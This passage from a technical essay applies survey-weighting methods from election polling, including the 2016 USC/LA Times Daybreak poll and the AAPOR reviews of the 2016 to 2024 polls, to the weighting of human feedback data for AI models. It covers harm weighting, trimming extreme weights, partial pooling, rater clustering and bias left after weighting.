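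Developers also have to choose how to weight subscription plans. Rijo reports that in September 2026, about three quarters of requests on the free plan and 57.6% on the cheap Go plan were unrelated to work. A developer that earns most of its revenue from higher-priced plans might reasonably want a target with more work in it. It can get the shares for either target from usage data, but has to choose between them on other grounds.

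Both of these targets treat every message as equally important. A wrong dose of medicine is worse than a clumsy limerick, and a developer can build that into the target by multiplying each class's share by the average cost $c_h$ of a bad answer:

$$t_h^{*}=\frac{t_h\,c_h}{\sum_k t_k\,c_k}.$$

Suppose errors in guidance are three times as serious as other errors. In the HelpSteer calculation with tutoring moved, the target share for guidance then rises from 20% to 43% and its weight from 1.5 to 3.3. The design effect increases from 1.50 to 2.02, so the same precision requires a third more comparisons. The relative seriousness of errors is a value judgement, and it is better to write it down than to weight by message counts alone, which treats all errors as equally serious.

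Harm weighting is weakest when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a tester needs about $1.4/p$ test prompts with no harmful answers to halve the odds of a harm rate of $p$ against a rate of $p/2$. That is 138 prompts when the suspected rate is 1%, but about 2,770 when it is 0.05%. A dataset of 10,000 prompts with HelpSteer's assumed mix would have only 1,300 about guidance. A weight of 3.3 makes them count as 4,300 in an average, but a tester would still have only 1,300 chances to see a rare error.

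## The 2016 USC/Los Angeles Times poll and extreme weights

The weights in the HelpSteer calculations stayed below 4. Weights for narrower groups can be far larger, and a few records can then shift the overall result. In the USC/Los Angeles Times poll of the 2016 US presidential campaign, one 19-year-old at times counted as much as 30 average respondents.

The University of Southern California (USC) ran the Daybreak poll with the Los Angeles Times. Most polls question new people each time, but Daybreak followed a panel of about 3,000. Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll* explains that about 400 panelists a day gave their percentage chance of voting and of choosing each candidate, and that USC published a seven-day average. Daybreak was the only major survey that consistently showed Donald Trump ahead of Hillary Clinton.

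### One person with 1% of the weight

In October 2016 Nate Cohn of the New York Times traced part of Trump's lead in the poll to a young black Trump supporter on its panel. Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* relays Cohn's finding that the man's weight reached 30 times the average and 300 times the smallest.

If 3,000 people have an average weight of 1, a weight of 30 is 1% of the total. Let $M$ be Trump's lead among everyone else, in percentage points. A certain Trump voter counts as a lead of 100, so adding him gives

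$$0.99\,M+0.01\times 100 = M+1-0.01\,M.$$

In a close race $M$ is only a few points, so including him moves the margin by about one point, as Cohn found. With an average weight, he would have moved it by 0.03 points.

His effect on the figures for black voters was much larger. They made up 12.8% of the target, so his 1% of the total weight was about 7.8% of theirs, and he could add nearly eight points to Trump's support among them.

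Both numbers depended on whether he answered that week. Techdirt reports that Clinton took the lead the one time he did not. Wang (2016), in *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll*, points out that a panel reduces false swings caused by changes in who responds, because it follows the same people. But that works only if the people with large weights keep responding.

### How the weight grew so large

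USC raked its sample to five sets of targets, which Meijer (2016), in *Weighting the Daybreak Poll*, lists: race, sex by education, sex by age, household size by income, and vote in 2012. None of them was a cell for young black men. Raking multiplies one factor from each set, so a person who belongs to several underrepresented groups gets the product:

$$w_i\;\propto\;a_{\text{race}}\times b_{\text{sex, education}}\times c_{\text{sex, age}}\times d_{\text{household}}\times e_{\text{past vote}}.$$

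Men aged 18 to 21 were 3.5% of the target, or about 106 people in a panel of 3,000. Suppose the panel had only 21 of them and half as many black members as it needed. A young black man's weight would then be multiplied by 5 for his age and sex and by 2 for his race, and a combined factor of 3 for education and household would bring it to 30. None of these adjustments looks alarming on its own, so an analyst has to inspect the final weights as well as the margins.

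Many pollsters would have trimmed the weight (capped it at some maximum), but USC chose not to. Meijer accepted larger standard errors in exchange for less bias, and also wanted a program that could run every night without technical trouble.

Meijer's targets cast doubt on Techdirt's claim that the man's weight rose further because he had not voted in 2012. People too young to vote in 2012 were a separate past-vote category, and its target of 6.9% equals the sum of the targets for men and women aged 18 to 21. Once the age groups matched their targets, that category did too, so past vote could affect his weight only indirectly.

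Weighting to past vote could also bias the poll because some people wrongly recall voting for the winner. Suppose a panel matches the population exactly, but 3% of its members voted for Mitt Romney in 2012 and now report voting for Barack Obama. Reported Obama voters are then 30.2% of the panel against a target of 27.2%, so raking cuts their weights by a tenth and raises those of reported Romney voters by 14%. Actual Obama voters fall from 27.2% to 24.5% of the total weight and actual Romney voters rise from 25.1% to 27.8%, so the weighting makes a representative sample lean Republican.

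USC had some evidence that people remembered their past votes well. Meijer reports that in an earlier panel, more than 90% of members gave the same account of their 2008 vote in 2012 as they had just after voting, though that still leaves room for an error of 3 in 100. The team also had a reason to use past vote, because people who skip elections tend to skip polls, and in 2016 those people leaned towards Trump.

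### How much the heavy weight mattered

The Los Angeles Times answered Cohn within a day with *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages*, which put the man's effect on Trump's support at "often less than a point". This is compatible with Cohn's figure. In a race tied at 45%, one certain Trump voter with 1% of the weight raises Trump's share by 0.55 points and lowers Clinton's by 0.45, moving the margin by one point. The newspaper also noted that a second young black man with a heavy weight supported Clinton. When both men answered, their effects largely cancelled out.

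USC made the data public, and several people reweighted it. Cohn used broader categories and stopped weighting by past vote, which moved the results by one to four points and put Clinton ahead in all but one of the poll's waves. The newspaper changed only the past-vote weighting and saw a shift of one to two points, so dropping past vote probably accounts for much of Cohn's shift.

Ernie Tedeschi, an economist, raked the sample to one trait at a time, left out past vote and took his income targets from a larger census survey. In Zhang, *Interview with Ernie Tedeschi, Economist, on Poll Re-Weighting*, he says his final estimate had Clinton ahead by 1.9 points, and she won the popular vote by about two. Tedeschi did not trim his weights either, which suggests that the poll could be fixed without trimming, although his simpler categories would have made extreme weights less likely.

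USC found a different cause for its poll's error. Its last poll had Trump ahead by three points, an error of five on the margin, and the weight given to the young man could explain at most one of those five points. *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll ‘did a great job. Shocking...’* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports that USC had recruited equally across ZIP codes. Rural ZIP codes hold fewer people, so rural areas got too many panel members. Weighting by age, race and sex left this excess in place within cells, where it biased the result because rural white women voted differently from urban white women of the same age. Adding an urban-rural target to the weighting put Clinton narrowly ahead.

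Tedeschi's changes and USC's rural correction each produced nearly the right answer, but they can't both fully explain the poll's error. Jill Darling, who directed the survey, told Data Skeptic that both dropping past vote and correcting for rural voters would have greatly overstated Clinton's support. Tedeschi acknowledged that he might have been right by accident. Agreement with a known result is weak evidence for a set of weights when the analyst can choose among many sets.

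The rural error also weakens USC's case for leaving weights untrimmed. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, argued that the man contributed to an "unbiased (but possibly noisier)" estimate, and that the published margins of error widened when he took part. Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, quotes this defence and rejects the claim that the estimate was unbiased. Because the poll had too many rural members inside its cells, its estimate was still biased despite the precision USC lost by keeping extreme weights.

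### Capping the weight of a rare prompt type

Human feedback data can produce equally large weights. Suppose a prompt type makes up 1% of a dataset of 10,000 comparisons and 20% of deployment traffic. Its 100 records each need a weight of 20, and the others need about 0.81. Kish's formula gives

$$D=\frac{0.20^2}{0.01}+\frac{0.80^2}{0.99}\approx 4.65,$$

so the effective sample size is about 2,150. The 100 rare records cause 4 of the 4.65.

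Capping their weight at 5 lowers the design effect to 1.24 and raises the effective sample size to 8,060. But the rare type's total weight is now 500 out of 8,500, so it counts for 5.9% of the estimate instead of 20%. *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Chen, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) describes a common variant that scales up the other weights to restore the original total, which would reduce the rare type's share to 5%.

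Whether the cap helps depends on how different the rare type is. Let $\delta$ be the gap between its average outcome and the average for everything else. Capping introduces a bias of $(0.20-0.059)\,\delta$, or about $0.141\,\delta$. The usual way to compare the two estimates is mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. For a yes/no outcome with a variance near 0.25, such as whether a new model wins the comparison, capping is better if

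$$(0.141\,\delta)^2<\frac{0.25\,(4.65-1.24)}{10{,}000},$$

which means a gap of less than about 6.5 percentage points. With 100,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the limit would be only 2.1 points, because more data shrinks the variance but not the bias.

A hundred records are too few to tell whether the gap is above or below 6.5 points, because the estimate has a standard error of 5 points. Chen and colleagues describe methods that estimate the mean squared error at each possible cap and choose the cap with the lowest estimate. Here, those methods would have to rely on the same noisy estimate of the gap.

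Other rules use only the weights, and they can give very different caps. Potter and Zheng tested several in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*. One sets the cap at the median weight plus four or five times the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the weights. In the example above, 99% of the weights are identical, so that spread is zero and the rule would remove the weighting. Another rule, from a US survey of school achievement, limits each squared weight to ten times the average squared weight and repeats until no weight exceeds the limit. In the same example, it would give a cap of about 3.2.

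Trimming has had mixed results in tests. Potter and Zheng drew 1,000 samples of census tracts and estimated five quantities. Trimming lowered the mean squared error for the three that were only weakly related to the weights, but could raise it where the relationship was strong. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that trimming seldom improved estimates of a mean. These tests used samples with known selection probabilities, where full weighting removes the bias, so full weights may perform better in them than on a feedback dataset that wasn't randomly sampled.

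### Merging and partial pooling

An analyst can also merge the rare type with a similar one. Suppose the neighbouring type has 9% of the data and 10% of traffic. The merged cell has 10% of the data and 30% of the target, so all its records get a weight of 3, and the design effect falls to 1.44. The rare type then counts for 3% of the estimate instead of 20%, and the other 17% goes to its neighbour. The bias therefore depends on the gap between those two types instead of the gap between the rare type and everything else. Merging has the lower mean squared error if the two types differ by less than about 5 points. That is more plausible for editing letters and editing essays than for editing letters and debugging.

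When a survey is weighted on many traits, the choice of which cells to merge becomes arbitrary. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (Si, Trangucci and colleagues, 2017) uses a New York survey with 2,002 respondents and eight weighting variables, which defined 48,000 cells. Most cells had to be empty, and two competent analysts could merge them in quite different ways.

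Gelman's remedy for the Daybreak poll, which Si and colleagues develop further, is multilevel regression and post-stratification. A model estimates the average outcome in each cell, pulling cells with little data towards what it predicts from the others, and the analyst then combines the estimates in the target's proportions. In the simplest version, which Chen and colleagues set out, a cell with $n_h$ records keeps a fraction

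$$k_h=\frac{n_h}{n_h+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

of its own average and takes the rest from the overall average. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance within cells and $\tau$ is the typical spread of the true averages between cells. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and $\tau$ is 10 points, a cell with one person keeps 4% of its own average and a cell with 100 records keeps 80%.

For the rare prompt type, this is about 16% of the estimate. The next table compares the methods for two sizes of gap. Typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

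| Method | Rare type's share | Typical error, 3-point gap | Typical error, 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1% | 0.76 | 1.96 |
| Weight capped at 5 | 5.9% | 0.70 | 1.52 |
| Partial pooling, $\tau$ = 10 points | 16% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Full weights | 20% | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The cap does better when the gap is small, but partial pooling can adapt to that. If prompt types usually differed by only 3 points, $\tau$ would be 3 and the rare type would get about 5.5%, close to what the cap gives it. Partial pooling can estimate $\tau$ from the other prompt types, whereas a cap of 5 is a guess. However, it needs a separate model for each outcome, while one set of weights works for every question about the data.

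### When Kish's formula misleads

The design effects above assume that the outcome has about the same average and variance in every cell. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, show that weighting can lower the variance of the average when the cells predict the outcome well. An unweighted average varies partly because the mix of cells changes by chance from sample to sample. Post-stratification fixes the mix at the target shares, so only the variation within cells remains.

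Suppose the cells account for a fraction $R^2$ of the outcome's variance $\sigma_y^2$ in the data. The unweighted average has variance $\sigma_y^2/n$ and the weighted one has $D\,(1-R^2)\,\sigma_y^2/n$. Weighting therefore lowers the variance if

$$R^2>1-\frac{1}{D}.$$

In one of Little and Vartivarian's simulations, cells explained about 80% of the outcome but had little to do with who responded. Weighting cut the typical error from 1.15 to 0.82, whereas Kish's formula predicted 1.05. In another, cells strongly affected who responded but had no relation to the outcome. There was no bias to remove, and weighting raised the error from 1.07 to 1.66. Little and Vartivarian conclude that an auxiliary variable should above all predict the outcome.

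The $R^2$ for pairwise comparisons is seldom close to the required value. In the earlier invented example about longer responses, prompt type explains only 4% of the variance in individual choices, while the design effect of 2.03 would require 51%. Kish's formula is therefore a reasonable guide for win rates. It is more likely to overstate the loss of precision for graded scores that depend heavily on the task.

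It can also understate how much precision the weighting loses. Suppose a model wins 95% of comparisons on ordinary prompts but only half on the rare type. Outcomes on ordinary prompts then hardly vary, while outcomes on the rare type, which have a weight of 20, vary as much as a yes/no outcome can. The true design effect is about 8.6 instead of 4.65, so the effective sample size is under 1,200.

### One rater in a thin cell

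Rare prompt types often need specialists, so one person may label most of a cell. That person's choices are not independent, because someone who prefers terse answers will favour them repeatedly.

Let $m$ choices by one rater each have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two of them have correlation $\rho$. Their sum has variance $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of their average:

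$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracket is the design effect from clustering. If we assume a correlation of 0.05, 100 choices by one rater have a design effect of 5.95 and are worth about 17 choices by different people. If ten raters make ten choices each, the 100 choices are worth about 69. A single rater's labels can never be worth more than $1/\rho$, or 20, however many the rater adds.

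A large weight magnifies this loss. If one rater labelled all 100 rare records and the other 9,900 are independent, the fully weighted design effect rises from 4.65 to about 24, so 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of roughly 410. Capping is then easier to justify, because it has the lower mean squared error for any gap up to about 16 points, rather than up to 6.5.

The young Trump supporter's repeated answers formed a cluster of this kind. If his answers had a correlation of 0.9 from week to week, ten of them would carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, so averaging the poll over many weeks would barely have reduced his influence. USC accounted for repeated answers by clustering its standard errors by respondent. A feedback team can do the same by resampling raters instead of records. But if a cell has only one rater, the data can't show how much raters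 disagree there, and the team needs a second rater to estimate the error.

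## US election polls of 2016, 2020 and 2024

The Daybreak poll was a single survey with unusual weights. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, reviewed hundreds of polls after each of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. These reviews can serve as tests of weighting, because most pollsters corrected a known fault after 2016 and the 2020 election showed how much the correction helped.

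The reviews measure error on the margin, which is one candidate's lead over the other in percentage points. Absolute error ignores the direction of a miss. Signed error keeps it, so misses in opposite directions cancel out in the average and only a shared tilt remains. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, recalculated the earlier years by the same rules, using polls from the last two weeks of each campaign. Every signed error here favoured the Democrats:

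| Average error on the margin, in points | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offices, absolute | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| All offices, signed | 3.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| National presidential polls, absolute | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| State presidential polls, absolute | 5.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| State presidential polls, signed | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

### 2016: a missing variable

On average, national polls in 2016 overstated Hillary Clinton's lead by only about one point. State polls did worse, especially in the Upper Midwest. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, attributed part of the error to many state pollsters not weighting by education, even though college graduates are more likely than other people to answer polls.

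The University of New Hampshire weighted its last poll by age, sex and region, and put Clinton 11 points ahead in the state, which she won by 0.4. Weighting by education as well would have produced a tie. Michigan State University had her 17 points ahead in Michigan, which she lost by 0.2, and education weighting would have reduced that lead to 10. Michigan State had finished most of its interviews by mid-October, so it missed a late swing to Trump, but the 13% of Michigan voters who decided in the final week favoured him by only 11 points. If they had been evenly split before, their shift would account for about 1.4 of the remaining ten points of error.

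The New Hampshire pollsters had left education out of their weighting for years without harm. In 2012 the least and the most educated voters both favoured Barack Obama, so having too many postgraduates in a poll made up for having too few people with little schooling. In 2016 support for Clinton rose steadily with education, so the same imbalance overstated her support.

Leaving a variable out of the weighting has the same effect as using the wrong target shares, because each group then counts at its share of the data. Suppose a poll has ten points too many postgraduates and ten points too few people who left education after high school. If both groups favour the Democrat by 15 points, the two errors cancel out. If postgraduates favour the Democrat by 20 points and the high-school group favours the Republican by 15, the poll overstates the Democrat's lead by 0.10 × (20 + 15) = 3.5 points,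 even though the sample is equally unbalanced in both cases.

So leaving a variable out of the weights can be harmless for one outcome but damaging for the next. A feedback team might find that prompt difficulty hardly affects which of two weak models wins, because both fail on hard prompts. If the team then permanently leaves difficulty out of its weights, it may misjudge a comparison between a weak model and a strong one.

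Only 18% of the final Michigan polls were weighted by education, compared with 52% of national polls. Many state pollsters also had a practical reason for leaving education out. They drew their samples from voter files, the official lists of registered voters, and weighted by what those files recorded, which included age, sex and voting history but not education. A team does the same with feedback data when it weights by task and language because those are the two fields in its logs.

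The evidence on education is mixed. Among five online pollsters that surveyed the same seven contests, the two that ignored education were about as accurate as the three that used it. Using five levels of education instead of three changed the estimates of four national polls by less than 0.4 points on average and did not consistently improve them.

### One poll, five results

Pollsters who agree that a sample needs weighting may still disagree about how to do it. In September 2016 Nate Cohn gave four teams the raw answers of 867 likely voters in Florida, from a poll by the New York Times and Siena College. Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, lists the results, and The Upshot (2016), the section of the newspaper that ran the experiment, describes the methods:

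| Team | Weighting | Who counted as a likely voter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | Census data on age, sex, education and race | People "almost certain" to vote | Clinton +3 |
| Ruffini | Voter file: age, race, sex, party registration | Based on voting history | Clinton +1 |
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Voter file: party registration, sex, race | All but those who said they were unlikely to vote | Clinton +4 |
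| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Multilevel model that included party registration | Based on voting history | Trump +1 |
| New York Times and Siena | Close to Ruffini's | Close to Ruffini's | Clinton +1 |

Gelman attributes his team's result mainly to party registration, because the sample had more registered Democrats than he expected among Florida's voters. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ruffini and Omero's team both weighted by party registration too and still had Clinton ahead. Omero's team counted 93% of the sample as likely voters, whereas Ruffini and Gelman's team both used voting history to identify likely voters. The Upshot notes that teams using voting history generally found better results for Trump. The choice of target population probably mattered at least as much as the weighting variables.

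Gelman considers the disagreement modest. The five margins have a standard deviation of about two points, while sampling error alone gives the margin in a poll of 867 people a standard error of about 3.4. But a larger sample would reduce only the sampling error, not the disagreement about the target. With 10,000 responses, a size feedback datasets often reach, the sampling error would be one point and the analysts' choices would become the larger source of uncertainty.

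The pollster G. Elliott Morris tried the same exercise on his own surveys in *All polls are models now* (2026). He weighted polls from May to July 2026 to four defensible targets for party identification. The Democrats' lead in the race for Congress was 7.1, 7.9, 8.7 or 9.2 points, depending on the target. Morris recommends publishing the range as well as the preferred figure.

He also suggests testing variables that have no official target. There is no official count of how many liberals vote, for example, but a pollster can guess their share, weight to it, and see whether the result changes. In a Wisconsin primary poll from August 2026, weighting ideology to match past exit polls moved the leading candidate's margin by about 11 points, even though the poll was already weighted by demographics and party. A feedback team could test prompt difficulty the same way, by having a language model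 grade its prompts and weighting them to several guesses about the mix of difficulty in traffic.

### 2020: education was not enough

Pollsters quickly took up the advice to adjust for education. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, by Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, found that 92% of the 317 state polls with known weighting methods did so. Yet from 2016 to 2020, the absolute error of national polls roughly doubled, and the tilt towards Democrats grew in both national and state polls. By the recalculated figures, the absolute error of state presidential polls fell somewhat.

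The task force ruled out several causes. Few voters decided late, and Trump's supporters were about as likely as Joe Biden's to vote after saying that they would. It then weighted 19 telephone polls to match the actual result. For the state polls, it grouped counties by their past votes and adjusted the weights until each group matched the certified votes for each candidate and the split between mail, early and election-day voting. It did this to see which other traits of the samples would change. For example, if the polls had contained too many graduates, the new weights should lower the share of graduates.

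In a national poll, the demographic shares barely moved, but the party shares did:

| Group | Original weights | Weighted to the result |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Aged 65 or over | 24.4% | 24.6% |
| White | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Republicans | 30.7% | 33.7% |
| Independents | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Democrats | 35.7% | 33.5% |

People's reported 2016 vote shifted even more. In the Wisconsin poll, the original weights gave Trump a three-point lead among people who had voted in 2016, close to his real lead of one. Reweighting the poll to match the 2020 result raised that lead to 12 points. The same adjustment produced a lead of 10 points in Florida and 8 in Pennsylvania, although Trump had won each by only about a point in 2016. The polls overstated Biden's support even though they had roughly the right mix of past Trump and Clinton voters.

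One explanation is that Trump's 2016 voters turned out again at a higher rate than Clinton's. In Wisconsin, they would have to have been about 25% more likely to vote again to turn a one-point lead into a 12-point lead. Even if all of them had voted, a fifth of Clinton's voters would have had to stay home, in the election with the highest turnout in decades. Sampling error in a single state poll could account for some of the gap. The other explanation is selection within cells, meaning that the past Trump voters who answered the poll were friendlier to Biden than those who didn't.

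County results give more direct evidence of such selection. The most pro-Trump counties, home to a fifth of the electorate, made up 23% of the national poll's weighted sample, so they were not underrepresented. But the poll's estimate of how they voted was further off than anywhere else. An analyst can check both a county's share of the electorate and its true average because officials publish the vote in each county, whereas nobody publishes the vote among Republicans or independents.

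### Why nobody could prove the cause

It is tempting to conclude from the shift in party shares that the polls had too few Republicans. The task force warned against this, because quite different faults produce the same pattern. Its example is a poll whose only problem is unaffiliated voters: those who like Biden are eager to answer, and those who like Trump refuse. With invented numbers, and an election that is really a tie, the test would give:

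| Party | True share | Share in the poll | True support for Biden | Support in the poll | Share after weighting to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 40% | 95% | 95% | 37.4% |
| Unaffiliated | 20% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 19.5% |
| Republicans | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 43.2% |

The poll gives Biden 54%. Weighting it to match the tie multiplies each Biden voter's weight by 50/54 and each Trump voter's by 50/46. This raises the Republican share by about three points and lowers the Democratic share by nearly as much, similar to the shift in the real national poll. The unaffiliated share hardly changes, although unaffiliated voters caused the entire error. Weighting can't add the unaffiliated Trump supporters missing from the poll, so it enlarges the group with the highest share of Trump voters, the Republicans.

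Deciding between the explanations would require data on how the people in each party who refused to take part had voted, and no such data exist. The American National Election Study, an academic survey with a response rate of 36.7%, offers some support for selection within cells. It overstated Biden's lead by 6.7 points in 2020, and Morris reports that its researchers found Trump supporters less likely to respond, and less likely to finish the interview, even after adjusting for demographics and geography.

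Weighting by party or past vote did not fix the polling error in 2020. The 46 state polls that weighted by party and the 22 that weighted by 2016 vote were about as inaccurate as the 249 that used neither. If the Republicans who answered differed from those who didn't, giving more weight to the ones who answered would not make the sample represent the rest.

### The bias left after weighting

The errors already described, from wrong target shares and from selection within cells, add up to the total error of a weighted poll. If $\hat t_h$ and $m_h^{\text{obs}}$ are the share and the average that the pollster uses for cell $h$, and $t_h$ and $m_h$ are the true ones, adding and subtracting $\sum_h t_h m_h^{\text{obs}}$ gives

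$$\sum_h \hat t_h\,m_h^{\text{obs}}-\sum_h t_h\,m_h=\sum_h(\hat t_h-t_h)\,m_h^{\text{obs}}+\sum_h t_h\,\big(m_h^{\text{obs}}-m_h\big).$$

Correct targets remove only the first sum. A larger sample collected in the same way would not remove the second, because the cell averages would still converge to the wrong values.

People who voted in 2020 but not in 2016 show how the two errors can offset each other. In the Michigan poll that Clinton and colleagues examined, these new voters made up 14% of respondents, while one voter file put their true share at 27%. Those who named one of the two main candidates favoured Biden by 56 points, but a rough estimate from changes in the vote totals suggests the true margin was 18 points.

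If all other voters were evenly split and the poll measured them correctly, the first sum is (0.14 − 0.27) × 56, or about −7 points, and the second is 0.27 × (56 − 18), or about +10. Together they make the poll three points too favourable to Biden. Correcting only the share of new voters would raise the error to ten points. Both benchmarks are crude, because voter files do not reliably track people who move and the vote totals also reflect people who switched parties.

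A small difference in willingness to respond is enough to create such gaps. Let a fraction $p$ of a cell support one candidate and respond at rate $r_1$, while the rest respond at rate $r_2$. Among respondents, the candidate's share is $p\,r_1/(p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2)$, and subtracting $p$ gives

$$m^{\text{obs}}-m=\frac{p(1-p)\,(r_1-r_2)}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2}.$$

If a cell is evenly split but 1% of Biden's supporters respond and only 0.9% of Trump's do, a difference of one person in a thousand, Biden gets 52.6% and appears to lead by 5.3 points. Morris cites an estimate that even the most rigorous random-sample surveys now get responses from 1.6% to 3.4% of the people they contact.

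The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when a cell is evenly split and close to zero when nearly everyone in it agrees. When they agree, it matters little which of them respond. A good auxiliary variable therefore sorts people into cells whose members mostly agree on the outcome. For elections, the obvious choice is how people voted last time.

### 2024: weighting on past vote

In the evenly split electorate above, weighting by past vote cuts the error from 5.3 points to about 1.0, a reduction of roughly 80%. This assumes the same difference in response rates and that 95% of each party's past voters stay loyal.

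Reweighting is similarly limited in real polls. Pasek and colleagues reweighted 50 surveys from October and November 2024 after the result was known. The 2020 vote alone accounted for between 50% and more than 80% of the relationship between the survey data and the 2024 results, and adding other political and demographic traits raised the range to 65–90%. No pollster could have achieved this before the election, because it depends on knowing who would turn out and how past voters would behave.

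Without that knowledge, the gain was smaller. The task force also reweighted raw data that pollsters had shared. On average, the unweighted data overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points. Demographic weights reduced this error to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, about 40% of the original error, though the 3.4 figure omits some polls that had not recorded past vote. Published polls that used past vote were not consistently more accurate than the others.

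Faulty memory is one reason. If 5% of each side misreport their past vote in the invented example, each past-vote cell becomes more mixed and the remaining error rises from 1.0 to 1.8 points. If one side misreports more often than the other, as in the recall example for the Daybreak poll, the weights add a further bias. Voter files show whether someone voted, so pollsters needn't rely on memory for that. The files don't show which candidate the person chose, and they contain wrong matches and outdated registrations.

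A second reason is that the last electorate never returns intact. The correct target is the past vote of the people who will vote this time. Let $v_D$ and $v_R$ be the two parties' shares of the last vote, and $q_D$ and $q_R$ the fractions of their voters who return. The Democratic lead to weight to is

$$\frac{v_D\,q_D-v_R\,q_R}{v_D\,q_D+v_R\,q_R}.$$

Suppose Democrats won the last election 52% to 48%, and 85% of Democratic voters return but 90% of Republican voters do. A pollster should then weight returning voters to a Democratic lead of 1.1 points in past vote, not 4. Weighting to the old result makes the target 2.9 points too Democratic. If 95% of each party's returning voters stay with their party, the estimated lead in the new election is about 2.6 points too Democratic.

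In 2024, turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in counties that had backed Biden, while most polls assumed that voters would be spread across counties much as before. Pasek and colleagues think this explains a moderate share of the remaining tilt in the polls. Many polls also underestimated how many people who had not voted in 2020 would vote in 2024, and this group leaned Republican.

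Selection within counties also persisted. In Republican-leaning counties, Republican voters were again harder to reach than their Democratic neighbours. Polls also overstated Kamala Harris's support among Hispanic voters.

Weighting by past vote also made polls agree more closely, which could be mistaken for accuracy. In battleground states, the standard deviation of poll margins fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3 in 2024. Some observers suspected that pollsters were adjusting their results to match one another. The task force found no evidence of this. When it weighted the raw data to common demographics and the 2020 vote, it got about the same narrow spread, so the polls agreed largely because they used similar weights. They also mostly missed in the same direction, which is why the signed error of national polls, 2.5 points, was almost as large as the absolute error of 2.6. Developers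 who all weight their data to ChatGPT's published usage would likewise get similar results, even if those figures poorly describe their own traffic.

Polls with similar overall margins also differed widely on individual groups. Some had Harris 25 points ahead among Hispanic voters and others had her behind. Estimates for young adults, white graduates and independents varied by 15 to 20 points. Weighting on past vote stabilizes the overall margin but allows errors in different groups to offset one another. Those errors matter more for a reward model than for an election forecast, because the model has to learn from the comparisons within each group.

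### Weighting to a population that does not exist yet

Pollsters need to match their samples to the people who will vote, and even a perfect census of current voters would not identify them. In CNN's Florida poll of October 2016, a reasonable guess about turnout made the estimate worse. The unweighted data had the margin almost exactly right, but the pollster's adjustments raised the black share of the sample from 10% to 14%. Because black respondents favoured Clinton by 92 points, the final figure overstated her margin by three points. Kennedy and colleagues note that the adjustment would probably have helped in a year with higher Democratic turnout. Across the 11 polls they could check, weighting and turnout models together reduced the overstatement of Clinton's margin by about two points.

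A better forecast of who will vote can also remove much of a poll's error. For the 2026 Wisconsin primary, Morris used the voter file to weight one pollster's interviews to match the kind of people who vote in August primaries. The error on the margin fell from about 24 points in the raw data to about 10. He did this after the election, when he knew which direction would help, but pollsters could have studied the pattern in the turnout records he used beforehand.

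Pollsters can give each respondent a probability of voting instead of sorting respondents into voters and non-voters. In 2024, firms that used probabilities were more accurate than firms that sorted. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that respondent $i$ will vote, the respondent's weight changes from $w_i$ to $w_i\pi_i$, so people who are less likely to vote count for less.

Developers can treat uncertain growth in the same way. Suppose health questions are 10% of traffic and have an even chance of doubling after a new feature, while other traffic stays constant. Their expected volume is 1.5 times their current volume, so their share of the expected total is 0.15/1.05, or 14.3%. This is a compromise between 10%, their share if they don't grow, and about 18%, their share if they double.

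### Different prompts under the same label

The bias from selection within cells has the same form for prompts. Here $m_h$ is the average outcome among all deployment prompts with label $h$, and $m_h^{\text{obs}}$ is the average among the kind of prompts with that label that end up in the dataset.

In an invented example, a new model beats an old one in 60% of comparisons on easy requests labeled "coding" and 40% on hard ones. The dataset's coding prompts are 80% easy, so the new model wins 56% of them. Coding traffic is 70% hard, so the true figure is 46%. If coding is 5% of the target, this ten-point gap adds only half a point to the overall estimate. If coding is 21%, as in the earlier calculation that included coding tools and business accounts, the gap adds 2.1 points. With either share, the new model appears to be better at coding when it is worse.

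Difficulty is easier to correct for than purpose, because it shows in a prompt's text and purpose may not. A team can have a classifier grade the difficulty of prompts in both the dataset and a sample of traffic, then split the coding cell in two, much as pollsters added education to their weighting. But a student and a hospital's database engineer can use the same words to ask why a query returns duplicate rows. The student may prefer a quick answer, while the engineer wants one that warns about deleting the wrong records. If students contribute most of the feedback, the cell's preferences will lean towards quick answers, and no classifier that reads only the prompt can tell the student's request from the engineer's.

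### Checking the result without an election

AAPOR's task forces could measure the bias left after weighting because every election ends in an official count. Feedback data have no equivalent, so to find out whether weighting worked, a developer has to draw a fresh random sample of traffic and have people judge the responses.

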